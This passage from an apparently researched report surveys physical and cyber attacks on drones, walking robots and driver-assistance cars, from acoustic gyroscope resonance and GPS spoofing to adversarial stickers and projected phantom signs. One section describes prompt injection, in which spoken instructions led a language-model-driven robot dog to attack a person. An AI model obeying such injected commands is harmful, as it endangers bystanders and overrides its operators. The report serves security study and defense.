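correction = (c − Pg) + I − DΔg.

Here c is the pilot's command, g is the gyroscope reading and Δg is its recent change. P and D are fixed numbers that set how strongly the drone reacts. I corrects for accumulated errors and was very small on this drone. The software adds the corrections to the throttle setting to get a speed command for each rotor, and keeps each command between 1,150 and 1,850.

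The correction levels the drone if it really is tilting, but if g is false, the rotors push just as hard against a tilt that does not exist. Large jumps in g and Δg also outweigh the pilot's command. During the attack, the rotor commands swung between the minimum and the maximum. Rotors that change speed like this cannot provide steady lift or keep the drone level, and the real tilting they cause adds to the errors in the readings. The drone dropped at once, although the pilot's controls were still set for a slow climb. It lost control and crashed in all 20 trials.

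Son and colleagues exposed 15 models of gyroscope to tones of up to 30,000 hertz, and seven of them resonated. A second drone used one of those seven models but kept flying, because the sound affected only the gyroscope's measurement of heading, which the drone also measured with a magnetic sensor.

The speaker was attached to the drone, 10 centimeters from the gyroscope, so the experiment does not show that anyone could bring down a drone from the ground. The team calculated the possible range instead. Sound of 108.5 decibels was enough to crash the drone, and the level L at a distance d from a source that produces L₀ at distance d₀ is

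L = L₀ − 20 log₁₀(d/d₀).

This gives a range of about 17 centimeters for the speaker in the experiment and 37.6 meters for a military-style acoustic device that produces 140 decibels at one meter. But the calculation assumes that the device is that loud at the drone's resonant frequency and that the air absorbs none of the sound. The attacker would also have to keep the device aimed at a moving drone.

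The simplest defense is to shield the gyroscope from the sound. The researchers tried foam, paper, acrylic and aluminum, which worked about equally well and reduced the effect on the three axes to 24%, 16% and 60% of its original level. In their simulation, 37% of the original disturbance was enough to swing the rotor commands across their full range. The shielding would therefore bring two axes below that level but leave the third above it, and a louder source could cancel the benefit. Shielding can also trap heat around the electronics. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023) note in *Un-Rocking Drones* that such physical measures require hardware changes, and they look for ways to recover the true readings from the disturbed ones.

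### False satellite signals

Attackers could use sound to make a drone fall, but not to steer it. False satellite navigation signals give them more influence over where the drone goes.

A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. It needs four because it has to calculate three coordinates and the error of its own clock. The signals travel 300 meters in a microsecond, so an attacker who imitates them with slightly different timing can shift the calculated position by a chosen amount.

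In 2012, a University of Texas team tried this on a small unmanned helicopter, the Hornet Mini, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, the team sent a false signal from half a mile away that made the receiver calculate that the drone was rising straight up. The drone then descended to correct the apparent climb. As in the sound experiment, the controller worked correctly but used a false measurement.

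The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls the team's test the first unequivocal demonstration that taking over a drone by GPS spoofing is technically feasible. Iran had claimed months earlier to have captured an American military drone this way, but the claim remained unproven. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) notes, however, that the drone in the Texas test was unprotected and the conditions were ideal.

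Forcing a drone down is also easier than steering it to a chosen place. To steer it, the attacker must predict how the autopilot will react, because they can change the position the drone calculates for itself but cannot send it commands. In 2014, Andrew Kerns, Shepard and Humphreys proposed a way to control a drone in motion, based on a simplified model of how it flies.

In *Hacking Drones*, Wesson and Humphreys (2013) called for technical measures to secure the radio signals that guide and control drones. A manufacturer can secure its own remote-control signal, but it cannot add proof of origin to signals from someone else's satellites. It can compare the position calculated from those signals with readings from the drone's motion sensors, which would not register a climb faked by false satellite signals. An attacker might then have to disturb the motion sensors as well, and Son and colleagues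 showed that sound can disrupt some of these sensors.

### Break-ins to robot dogs and humanoids

By the mid-2020s, walking robots had become cheap enough for many laboratories and companies to buy. Much of the security research on them concerns robots from one Chinese manufacturer, Unitree, whose G1 humanoid costs about $20,000. In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, a write-up of how an attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a G1.

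*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) summarizes the attack, which combined several weaknesses. The robot accepted some Bluetooth messages from devices it had never paired with. A secret key protected its more sensitive functions, but Unitree's cloud service gave that key to anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. A memory error in the robot's software then gave the attacker administrator rights.

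A hacked G1 could attack another G1 in range. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) repeats Laflamme's claim that the attack could keep spreading this way indefinitely. Valasek and Miller had warned of a similar worm for cars but never wrote one. Laflamme did test the spread, but only with two robots in the same room, so it is unclear how far the attack would spread in a building with dozens.

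Unitree paid Laflamme $5,000 for the findings and added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), this closed the route to other people's robots, but owners could still obtain the keys to their own. By the time Laflamme published, a worm would therefore probably have had more trouble spreading between owners, although a company's own fleet might still have been at risk. The Bluetooth weaknesses were in the robot itself, and The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixed them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates them high severity and classifies them as a missing authentication check.

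The same kinds of mistake had turned up in Unitree's products before:

- In 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a service on the Go1 robot dog that Unitree had not told owners about and that outsiders could misuse. They confirmed it on each other's robots. As Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports, they could not tell whether Unitree had created a backdoor on purpose or had simply programmed carelessly.
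- Later that year, researchers disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in four Unitree models that could also spread from robot to robot. In IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the security researcher Víctor Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth, but adds, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real."
- In February 2026, an entry in the US vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), reported that outsiders could get hold of the key material protecting Unitree's firmware updates. They could then alter an update, and the robot would still accept it. The problem appeared to affect every model that Unitree sold at the time.

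An engineer who had read about the Jeep hack would recognize most of these faults, such as the unauthenticated connections and the altered firmware, and would know how to fix them.

Laflamme writes that an attacker could listen and watch through the G1 robot, or disable its collision detection, which is a danger because the robot weighs about 90 pounds. An attacker could also replace its image-recognition models, or install versions with a backdoor, which work normally until a particular trigger appears. Someone with that much access would not need carefully designed stickers to cause recognition errors, because changing the model directly is easier.

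### Talking a robot into an action

Some robots now use a language model to choose their actions. The model receives the developer's instructions, a description of the available movements, and whatever the robot hears or reads. It then selects a movement, which ordinary control software carries out.

All of these inputs reach the model as language, and the words don't reliably show who has the authority to give orders. In a prompt injection, an outsider exploits this by speaking or writing instructions that the model follows instead of its developer's or user's. The CAN bus has a similar weakness, but an attacker has to know the car's messages to exploit it. The attacker who designed stickers for a stop sign needed a copy of the model. Someone may be able to attack a robot by talking to it, without such knowledge or a copy of its model.

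At a 2025 event of the CCC, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented attacks on Unitree robots. They exploited ordinary flaws in the Bluetooth, radio and cloud connections and also attacked the AI agent that operates the robot. According to the title of their talk, tricking the agent could lead to taking over the robot remotely.

Public demonstrations can make it hard to tell how much a spoken command achieved by itself. *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, describes a G1 that hit a mannequin over the head after a single spoken command at a conference in Shanghai in late 2025. But the report also says the security team had gained access to the robot's operating system and taken control of its motors. The command may have exploited the language model, or it may only have started an action that the break-in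 had made possible.

A demonstration at Black Hat USA in August 2026, called "kinetic prompt injection", appears to be a clearer case. Its target was a Unitree Go2 robot dog. According to the headline of a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, people merely talked to the robot and it attacked a person. A stage demonstration proves that such an attack can work, but not how often it would work with another robot, another voice or background noise.

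Authentication helps less here than it did for the Raven. A surgical robot should obey only one surgeon, so it can reject every other message. A robot that guides visitors or helps in a shop has to respond to strangers, and a signature cannot show whether a stranger's request is harmless. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this defense relies on the model the attacker is trying to mislead.

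A more dependable approach is to use software that caps the robot's speed and force and stops it before it hits someone, regardless of what the model decides. The Raven had such limits, and they held even when an attacker sent the commands, though the attacker could use them to halt the robot. On the G1, however, an intruder with administrator rights could switch off collision detection, so limits on a language model's actions are only as secure as the ordinary software that enforces them.

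## Tests on commercial and complete driving systems

By the end of 2018, researchers had shown that stickers could make a detector miss a stop sign, but they had not shown that a car would drive past the sign as a result. Testing this required either a commercial car or a complete driving software system. Commercial cars are difficult to study because manufacturers keep their models secret and a successful attack could cause a collision.

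### From a wrong detection to a wrong movement

A wrong detection has to get past several other parts of a driving system before it changes how the car moves. The tracker filters out short errors. Hiding a stop sign from the camera achieves little if the map already lists it. Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, may restore an object that one sensor missed. Even if an error reaches the planner, it may not affect the route. For example, the planned route probably stays the same if a parked car on the other side of the road disappears from the data.

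In their 2025 review, Zhang and colleagues drew each attack as a graph that runs from the physical trick, through the errors that follow, to a consequence such as a collision. Each step can depend on a condition, such as the lidar data outweighing the camera data. Researchers have rarely tested this condition. Of 59 attacks on object detection or position estimation, they tried only four on a system that combined sensors.

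Planning software adds easily overlooked conditions that an attack must meet. Baidu's Apollo uses a trained model to predict the movement of other road users only if they are close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise it relies mainly on the lanes. It may also skip the prediction for objects that hardly move. In one published attack, researchers placed objects around a parked car so that a driving system would expect the car to move and brake for it. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo would not make a prediction for a parked car.

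In driver assistance, there is also a human who can brake or take the wheel.

### Sign attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of sign attacks on commercial cars, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Earlier studies had each tested sticker or poster attacks on at most one commercial model, and one of those studies did not name the car.

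The team borrowed or rented four cars, which they call C1 to C4. By agreement with the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. C1 could recognize stop signs, C3 and C4 could recognize speed limits, and C2 could recognize both.

They tested three published methods for using stickers to hide a sign from a detector, choosing them because each had already worked on models it was not designed for. Eykholt and colleagues had used one against YOLO in 2018. The others came from papers by Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). None of the code was public, so the team rebuilt all three methods with advice from the original researchers. They had no access to the cars' own models and computed each pattern against two public detectors, YOLO version 5 and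 Faster R-CNN. The three methods, two detectors and five pairings of a car and a sign type gave 30 combinations.

The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. A driver approached the sign at 5 miles per hour from about 50 meters away, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car's display did not show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit sign while the car was passing it.

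The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run. The altered signs gave these results:

| Method | Success against other models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Published success rates on research models poorly predicted which attacks would work on these cars. The method with the lowest published rate fooled a recent production car. The one with the highest rate fooled none of the cars, although Jia and colleagues had reported success against a commercial car.

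The 6.7% figure is the share of combinations that worked, not the chance that a particular car will miss an altered sign. An attacker needs only one working pattern, and two patterns worked on C2 every time. The team reported the results to all the manufacturers.

The few repetitions and low speed also make the 28 failures less conclusive. An attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 meters, compared with about 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour, so its camera has far more chances to detect the sign.

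The team estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because the team tested only four cars but counted the sales of all five possible brands. It also assumed that all of a brand's models recognize signs in the same way. If the untested car was the Toyota, the share falls to about 19% even with that assumption.

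The test also measured only what the cars displayed. It went further than testing a detector alone, but it did not show that the attack changed how the cars moved.

### How cars store a sign

Three of the four cars had a feature the researchers call spatial memorization. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has passed that position.

To test this, the team parked each car and showed it a sign for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove the car past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign stored in every trial, while C1 never did. An ordinary tracker typically keeps an object for at most three seconds after last detecting it.

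The design makes sense for drivers. A speed limit applies from the sign onward, so the cars displayed a new limit only as they passed the sign. A stop sign still applies even if a truck briefly blocks it from view.

When a car stores the signs it detects, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while one who wants to make a false sign appear has to succeed only once.

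Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that this may be a major reason why the attacks failed. It cannot be the only one, because all six altered stop signs failed against C1, which had no such memory. Two of the signs did fool C2, which had it. A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that a pattern computed for one model often does not work on another.

### Hiding a sign and faking one

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a car has ten separate moments at which it could detect and store a stop sign, and that the stickers hide the sign at each moment with a probability of 0.85. If the moments are independent, the sign stays hidden throughout with a probability of

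0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20,

or about 20%. Now suppose that an attacker displays a false sign that the car detects at each moment with a probability of only 0.15. The chance that the car stores it at least once is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%.

Real moments are not independent, because the stickers, camera and light stay the same during an approach and consecutive frames look almost alike. A detector that misses the sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case where all ten moments have the same outcome, the sign stays hidden 85% of the time and the car stores the false sign only 15% of the time. The results on the four cars suggest strong dependence, because every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three.

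Wang, Xie and colleagues turned the idea into a formula that other researchers can apply to tests of a detector. Let d be the distance over which the system would normally detect the sign, divided into n bands, and let fᵢ be the share of frames in band i in which the attack hides the sign. If the car travels at speed v and needs a time t to store a sign, it has d/(vt) chances to do so. The estimated probability that the sign stays hidden is

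Π fᵢ^(d/(nvt)),

where Π multiplies the terms for all the bands. If fᵢ is instead the share of frames in which the detector reports a false sign, the probability that the system stores the false sign is

1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt)).

Both formulas assume independence. If f is 50% in every band and the car has five chances, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and a false sign 97% of the time.

The team then measured the three sticker methods again, this time against the detectors for which they were designed, at distances of up to 30 meters:

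| Method | Average share of frames hidden | Lowest share in any band | Estimated chance that the sign stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 meters) | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 meters) | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 meters) | 5.2% |

Because the formula multiplies the bands together, a single band where the stickers work badly can ruin the whole attack.

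The estimates depend heavily on t, the time a car takes to store a sign. The team knew only that one second was enough for three of the cars, so they averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to one second. For the Eykholt stickers at 30 miles per hour, the formula gives about 15% if t is one second and about 2% if it is half a second.

A low estimate does not always mean that the car is safe, because the formula counts an attack as a failure even if the car detects the sign just before reaching it, when storing the sign in memory no longer helps. A car at 30 miles per hour needs 15 meters to stop, and the Eykholt stickers were least effective within that distance. For the three distance bands beyond 15 meters, with a storage time of one second, the same formula gives about an 85% chance that the sign stays hidden until it is too late to stop. The stickers may not account for all of that, since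 the 2023 simulations showed that a detector can miss ordinary signs at long range.

The memory helps an attacker who uses false signs. Zhao and colleagues had designed attacks that hide real signs and attacks that fake them. When the attacker had access to the model, the estimated success rate was 45% for hiding a sign and 88% for faking one. Against six other models, the rates were 12% and 64%. The frame-by-frame figures had instead shown hiding to be more effective, by a factor of about three when the attacker had access to the model. All these figures come from public detectors, since the team did not try false signs on the four cars.

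The best-known sticker result, a stop sign labeled as a speed limit, fits neither case. Its effect would depend on whether a later label replaces the stored one, which the team left open. If the first label stays, the attack has to work at the greatest distance. If newer labels replace it, the last one before the car passes a speed-limit sign determines what the driver sees.

### Stickers on the road

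Lane-keeping systems steer by lane markings, so altering the markings is a more direct way to move a car. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The lab, which had got past a Tesla's gateway in 2016, used administrator access to the Autopilot computer to feed altered images into the vision software and read the results. The finished markings did not require access to the car's computer.

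The researchers first tried to hide a real lane line. Patches around the line removed it from the car's display, but they were so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The researchers concluded that lane recognition was robust and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

That led them to try creating a false lane instead, since a model that can recognize a line from a few fragments may also detect one where none exists. Three small squares in a digital image were enough to produce a false lane. The researchers then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection. With Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, switched on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane line and drove into the oncoming lane. The lab did not report a success rate. Sato and colleagues later found a similar trade-off in lidar detectors.

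In a statement that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, Tesla replied that the sticker attack was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be ready to. A level 2 system is supposed to have this kind of driver supervision. But Tesla didn't dispute in the statement that the car followed the stickers, and the researchers pointed out that the software should have rejected a lane that led into oncoming traffic.

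The lab also attacked the automatic wipers, which used a camera and a trained model instead of a rain sensor. Faint digital noise raised the model's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82. The researchers could not reproduce that noise physically, so they showed patterns on a television in front of the car and adjusted them based on the car's response until the wipers started on a dry windshield. Tesla said the situation was unrealistic and not a safety issue, which seems right.

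The researchers gained much more control over the car by breaking into the Autopilot computer than by using the stickers. They steered it with a gamepad over a wireless connection, and could do so without restrictions at high speed while adaptive cruise control was on. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability with updates in 2017 and 2018, before the lab reported this research.

### Tape on a speed-limit sign

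Researchers at the security company McAfee spent 18 months attacking sign recognition. They first computed stickers that fooled a classifier connected to a webcam. They then tested the stickers against two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, whose first-generation Autopilot hardware used a Mobileye camera with the EyeQ3 chip. The camera misread a 35-mile-per-hour sign as 85.

The researchers removed stickers one at a time to see when the attack would stop working. They found that a single two-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle stroke of the 3 was enough. Anyone could copy the tape without the model that the researchers had needed to design the original stickers.

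The error could affect the car's speed because the driver could set the cruise control to the detected limit by double-tapping a lever. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020), both cars sped up by 50 miles per hour. In McAfee's own account, however, the car started to accelerate toward 85 miles per hour, and the driver, who knew about the tape, braked well before it reached that speed. The attack seemed to work only with the first version of the cruise-control feature.

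McAfee notified both companies in the fall of 2019, and neither planned to fix the existing hardware. Mobileye told MIT Technology Review that the altered sign would fool a person too, and that autonomous vehicles would also rely on other information, such as maps. McAfee said many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration, but it did not report what speed limit they read. A driver on an ordinary street would be suspicious of an 85-mile-per-hour limit, and a car with a map could also check whether the limit was plausible.

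A 2020 car with Mobileye's newest camera did not misread the sign, although McAfee described its testing of that car as very limited.

### Projected signs and pedestrians

An attacker can project a false sign without touching a real one. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera that warns the driver but doesn't control the car. They flew a drone with a projector near a moving car on a street with a speed limit of 30 km/h. The camera registered the projected sign and displayed a limit of 90 km/h.

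In tests with a projection screen, the camera detected false signs from about 5 to 16 meters away, depending on their size, even when they appeared for only a tenth of a second. The signs' colors made no difference, but the camera ignored speed limits on a star, a triangle and the other wrong shapes tested. It was less strict about numbers, displaying a projected limit of 88 as 80 and one of 190 as 110. The projections worked best in the evening and at night.

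A second project, *Phantom of the ADAS* by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, included tests on cars that act on what they detect. The team used cars with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and 3. A Tesla Model X braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road. In another test, projected lane lines made a Model X move toward oncoming traffic, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*.

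The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a solid object where there was only light. Nassi and colleagues think that Tesla, as a precaution, let the car react to anything the camera detected. The policy is reasonable because a car that ignored everything its radar missed might hit a real pedestrian. But it means that the extra sensors offered no protection against a false object in the camera image.

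The team also hid a false stop sign in a video advertisement. *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) describes adding the sign to nine consecutive frames, half a second in total, and playing the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped. Accounts differ on how short the flash can be. The project's website mentions 0.125 seconds for the Tesla, while *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, summarizing a *Wired* article, gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye.

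Tesla declined to comment on the findings because some of the early tests had used an experimental stop-sign feature that the researchers had switched on themselves. That objection does not apply to the tests with a projected pedestrian or lane lines, for which the researchers said they had made no such change. The researchers told Threatpost that Mobileye had responded that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest", since the system had detected an image of a sign and recognized it.

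Mobileye's argument is reasonable, because a person would also recognize the projection as a picture of a speed-limit sign. But the system lacked a way to tell a picture of a sign from a real one. Nassi and colleagues built a program to do this, using four small trained models to evaluate an object's light, surroundings, surface and depth. In their tests, it caught 99.4% of the false objects without rejecting any real ones. *MobilBye* suggests adding a digitally signed code to each real sign, but that would require new signs on every road.

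### The driver as a safeguard

Tesla's response to the lane test relies on the driver to correct the car, and how well that works depends on how much time the driver has. A driver may notice in time that the car is drifting across an intersection or accelerating on a quiet street. But if the car brakes suddenly for a projected image of a pedestrian, the car behind may hit it before anyone can react.

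*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) describes an attack on the camera-based model in a cruise control system that follows the car ahead. The researchers tested it using control software from a production system, a real vehicle and a driving simulator, and accounted for both automatic emergency braking and a driver who intervenes. Their attack caused hazards 142.9 times as often as the simpler attacks they compared it with, though the ratio may be that large only because the simpler attacks almost never worked. The paper also stresses the role of drivers and basic safety functions in preventing harm.

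Some recent attacks are designed to take effect too late for a correction. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses pictures that look right only from a particular viewpoint and tests them in CARLA, a driving simulator, at 20 to 50 miles per hour. In sunny and cloudy conditions, the attack always succeeded when the car was 7 to 8 meters away. Even with hard braking, a car traveling faster than about 22 miles per hour can't stop within 8 meters. These driving tests used no real cars, so they don't show how a driver or a commercial system would respond.

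### Which chains of error researchers have tested

The table combines the conditions that Zhang and colleagues identify with the most realistic tests described so far:

| Error and consequence | What has to be true | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden stop sign, car runs it | No map lists the sign, and the attack works throughout the approach | Driving simulator; on a production car, only a missing display |
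| Altered speed limit, car speeds up | The cruise control uses the detected limit | 2016 Tesla began to accelerate (McAfee) |
| False lane line, car enters oncoming lane | Steering relies on the camera alone | Tesla Model S (Tencent Keen Security Lab) |
| False pedestrian, car brakes | The camera outweighs the other sensors | Tesla Model X (Nassi and colleagues) |
| False lidar obstacle, car brakes hard | The lidar outweighs the camera, and the obstacle appears close | Apollo's simulator, with points added by computer |
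| Obstacle missing from lidar data, car hits it | The lidar outweighs the camera | Slow vehicle running Autoware hit an inflatable car |
| Wrong prediction of another car's path, car brakes or crashes | The error lasts for several frames | Mostly single moments; an error lasting six frames was much harder to produce |

In all the attacks that changed how a commercial car drove, the car acted directly on what its camera detected, and nothing else overruled it. When an attack must pass through more steps to affect the car's driving, researchers have usually tested some of those steps and assumed the rest would work.

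Zhang and colleagues tested three new attacks on recorded driving data. In one, they switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded its record of the car, and the system stopped predicting where the car would go. In another, they delayed the lidar data by a second, and a vehicle 10 meters ahead disappeared from the combined camera and lidar result. In the third, they shifted the autonomous vehicle's estimated position by less than a meter, and the system predicted that another car would accelerate toward it. They put these errors directly into the data, so the experiments show how an error could spread through the software but not that an attacker could cause it from outside.

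All of the commercial systems in these tests were driver-assistance systems. Self-driving cars typically compare their position with a detailed map and rely heavily on combining several kinds of sensor, so fewer of the conditions in the table are likely to hold for them. Driving models trained end to end are harder to judge from this evidence because they have no separate tracker or fusion step to examine. Researchers would have to test their driving as a whole.

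## Attacks outside research and the rules that followed

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far. Thieves, pranksters and protesters have also attacked cars and robots, but with simpler tools, such as a borrowed password or a traffic cone.

### The search for a malicious crash

Investigators do not seem to have publicly blamed any road crash on a malicious remote takeover. There is also no well-known crash caused by a spoofed sensor or an altered sign, although investigators are less likely to look for those causes.

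Consumer Watchdog (2019), an American advocacy group for stricter car security, had good reason to publicize any harmful attack. It counted more than half a dozen high-profile hacks of connected cars and called them all "benign demonstrations", though it thought a damaging attack was inevitable unless security improved. In July 2026, Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* still rated data theft and the disabling of whole fleets as more realistic threats than remote hijacking.

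Carmakers sometimes overstate their security record. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, testified at the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026) hearing on self-driving cars. When senators asked whether anyone had ever been able to take control of a Tesla, he said no. Guessing Headlights' *Tesla Told Congress No One Has Ever Taken Control of Its Cars* gives two counterexamples. In 2016, Keen Security Lab remotely interfered with a Model S's brakes. A year later, the researcher Jason Hughes got into the server that sends commands to Tesla's cars and, from hundreds of miles away, activated Summon, a feature that moves an empty car. Tesla fixed both problems. Moravy's answer is defensible only if he meant malicious attackers.

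The lack of a known crash is fairly weak evidence that no attack has happened. Valasek and Miller's attack on the Jeep left almost no forensic evidence, and a laser aimed at a lidar leaves nothing at the scene. An altered sign stays in place, but an investigator would have to think to check it. In 2016 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that NHTSA had not formally defined its role in responding to a real cyberattack on vehicles. An attack on thousands of cars at once would be hard to miss, so the lack of known crashes is better evidence against large attacks than against occasional small ones.

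Published totals of "attacks" don't establish how often vehicles have been attacked outside research. The companies that compile them often combine thefts, data breaches and research demonstrations, and many of these companies sell car security products. VicOne's *2026 automotive cybersecurity report* (2026), for example, sorts threats to entertainment systems into past, present and future, with "AI-powered attacks" in the last group. This may help a carmaker plan, but it is not a record of what attackers have done. Academic reviews can also group real incidents with research, as *Connected and Exposed* (2025) does when it refers to "cyber incidents and experiments" together as demonstrations of remote access.

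Drones are the clear exception. In the war in Ukraine, both armies routinely try to divert or bring down each other's drones by jamming satellite navigation or by spoofing it, as the University of Texas team did in 2012.

### Thefts, pranks and protests

Theft is almost certainly the most common cyber-physical attack on cars. In a relay theft, two thieves relay wireless signals between a car and a key inside the owner's house, so the car unlocks and starts as if the key were beside it. In November 2017, police in the English West Midlands released video of two men stealing a Mercedes this way. The thieves do not need to break the key's encryption, just as Petit and colleagues did not need to understand the lidar pulses they relayed. Some newer keys prevent relay theft by measuring the signal's travel time, which a relay increases.

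Other thieves connect directly to the CAN bus. They remove a headlight or a body panel to reach the network cables, then send fake messages confirming a valid key, according to *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025). The paper cites the engineer Ken Tindell, who helped investigate the theft of a Toyota RAV4 in London in July 2022. Its owner, the car security researcher Ian Tabor, had found damage around a headlight some weeks earlier. Designing a device for this kind of theft takes considerable skill, but criminals can buy one ready-made and use it with very little. Neither method involves AI.

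In early 2010, more than 100 customers of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or that their horns would not stop. The dealership had fitted the cars with a device that could sound the horn or keep the engine from starting if the buyer fell behind on payments. Some customers missed work, and some disconnected the battery to silence the horn. Police arrested a recently laid-off employee. The dealership had closed his account, but police said he had logged in with a colleague's. The attack required a password but no special equipment or technical skill, and the device had no AI.

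The man in the Texas case no longer had any authority over the system, but he knew how it worked and had a valid login, unlike a typical outside attacker. Verifying that commands came from the dealership's system would not have stopped him, because his commands did come from it.

The best-known attack on AI-driven cars used traffic cones. In July 2023, Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that opposed the expansion of driverless taxis, began placing cones on the hoods of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis. The cars stopped and generally stayed put until someone removed the cone. The attack required no knowledge of the software, and it worked because there was no driver to get out and remove the cone. Stopping was a sensible response to a real cone on the hood, so the attack did not fool a trained model. As with the Raven surgical robot, the attackers used a safety stop to disable the machine.

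Pranksters can also disrupt robotaxis without touching the cars. In 2025, a prankster caused a robotaxi traffic jam in San Francisco by arranging 50 simultaneous Waymo bookings, according to Guessing Headlights. The booking app worked normally throughout.

In May 2024, strangers took control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuums in several American cities. They used one in Minnesota to shout racist insults at a family through its speaker, and one in Los Angeles to chase its owner's dog. They could also watch through the cameras. Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other websites. A separate PIN was supposed to protect the camera and remote control, but security researchers had already shown that attackers could bypass it because only the phone app checked it.

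Trying leaked passwords takes little skill, though bypassing the PIN takes somewhat more. The vacuums used AI to recognize obstacles, but the attackers didn't need to mislead it because they could control the vacuums remotely, as the owner could. Unitree's humanoid robots, which are much heavier, had comparable access flaws.

These cases also suggest why attackers outside research have not used adversarial stickers. A thief wants the car undamaged, and a protester who wants to stop a robotaxi can use a cone. A person who wants to cause a crash at an intersection can steal the stop sign, which affects human drivers too. Stickers would make more sense for an attacker trying to affect automated cars without alerting people nearby, but no such attacker is publicly known.

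### Counting vulnerabilities

In October 2026, the University of Gothenburg publicized a study of 413 vulnerabilities in automotive software. Some of the coverage misreported it as a test of cars. *Hackeři mohou převzít kontrolu nad autem, aniž by se ho dotkli*, an article by Boháč on a Czech business site, described hackers who examined the latest vehicles and in some cases took over the steering and brakes.

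Srijita Basu and four colleagues at Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology collected flaws that others had reported to the US National Vulnerability Database between January 2022 and September 2024. They classified each flaw by the software it affected, its severity and the stage of development at which it arose. They did not test any cars. Their paper appeared in *Software Quality Journal* in September.

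Öz (2026) reports in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* that external applications, such as phone apps and websites, accounted for 36.2% of the flaws, or about 150. Chips and embedded software accounted for 23.5%, and telematics, which records and transmits data about the car, for 14.8%. The flaws most often arose when programmers wrote the code.

The share of reported connected-car flaws that were in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled since the previous decade. Nordqvist (2026), in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, points out that this figure describes the mix of reported flaws, not a driver's chance of being attacked. The share could rise because apps have become less secure, cars come with more of them, or more researchers are testing them.

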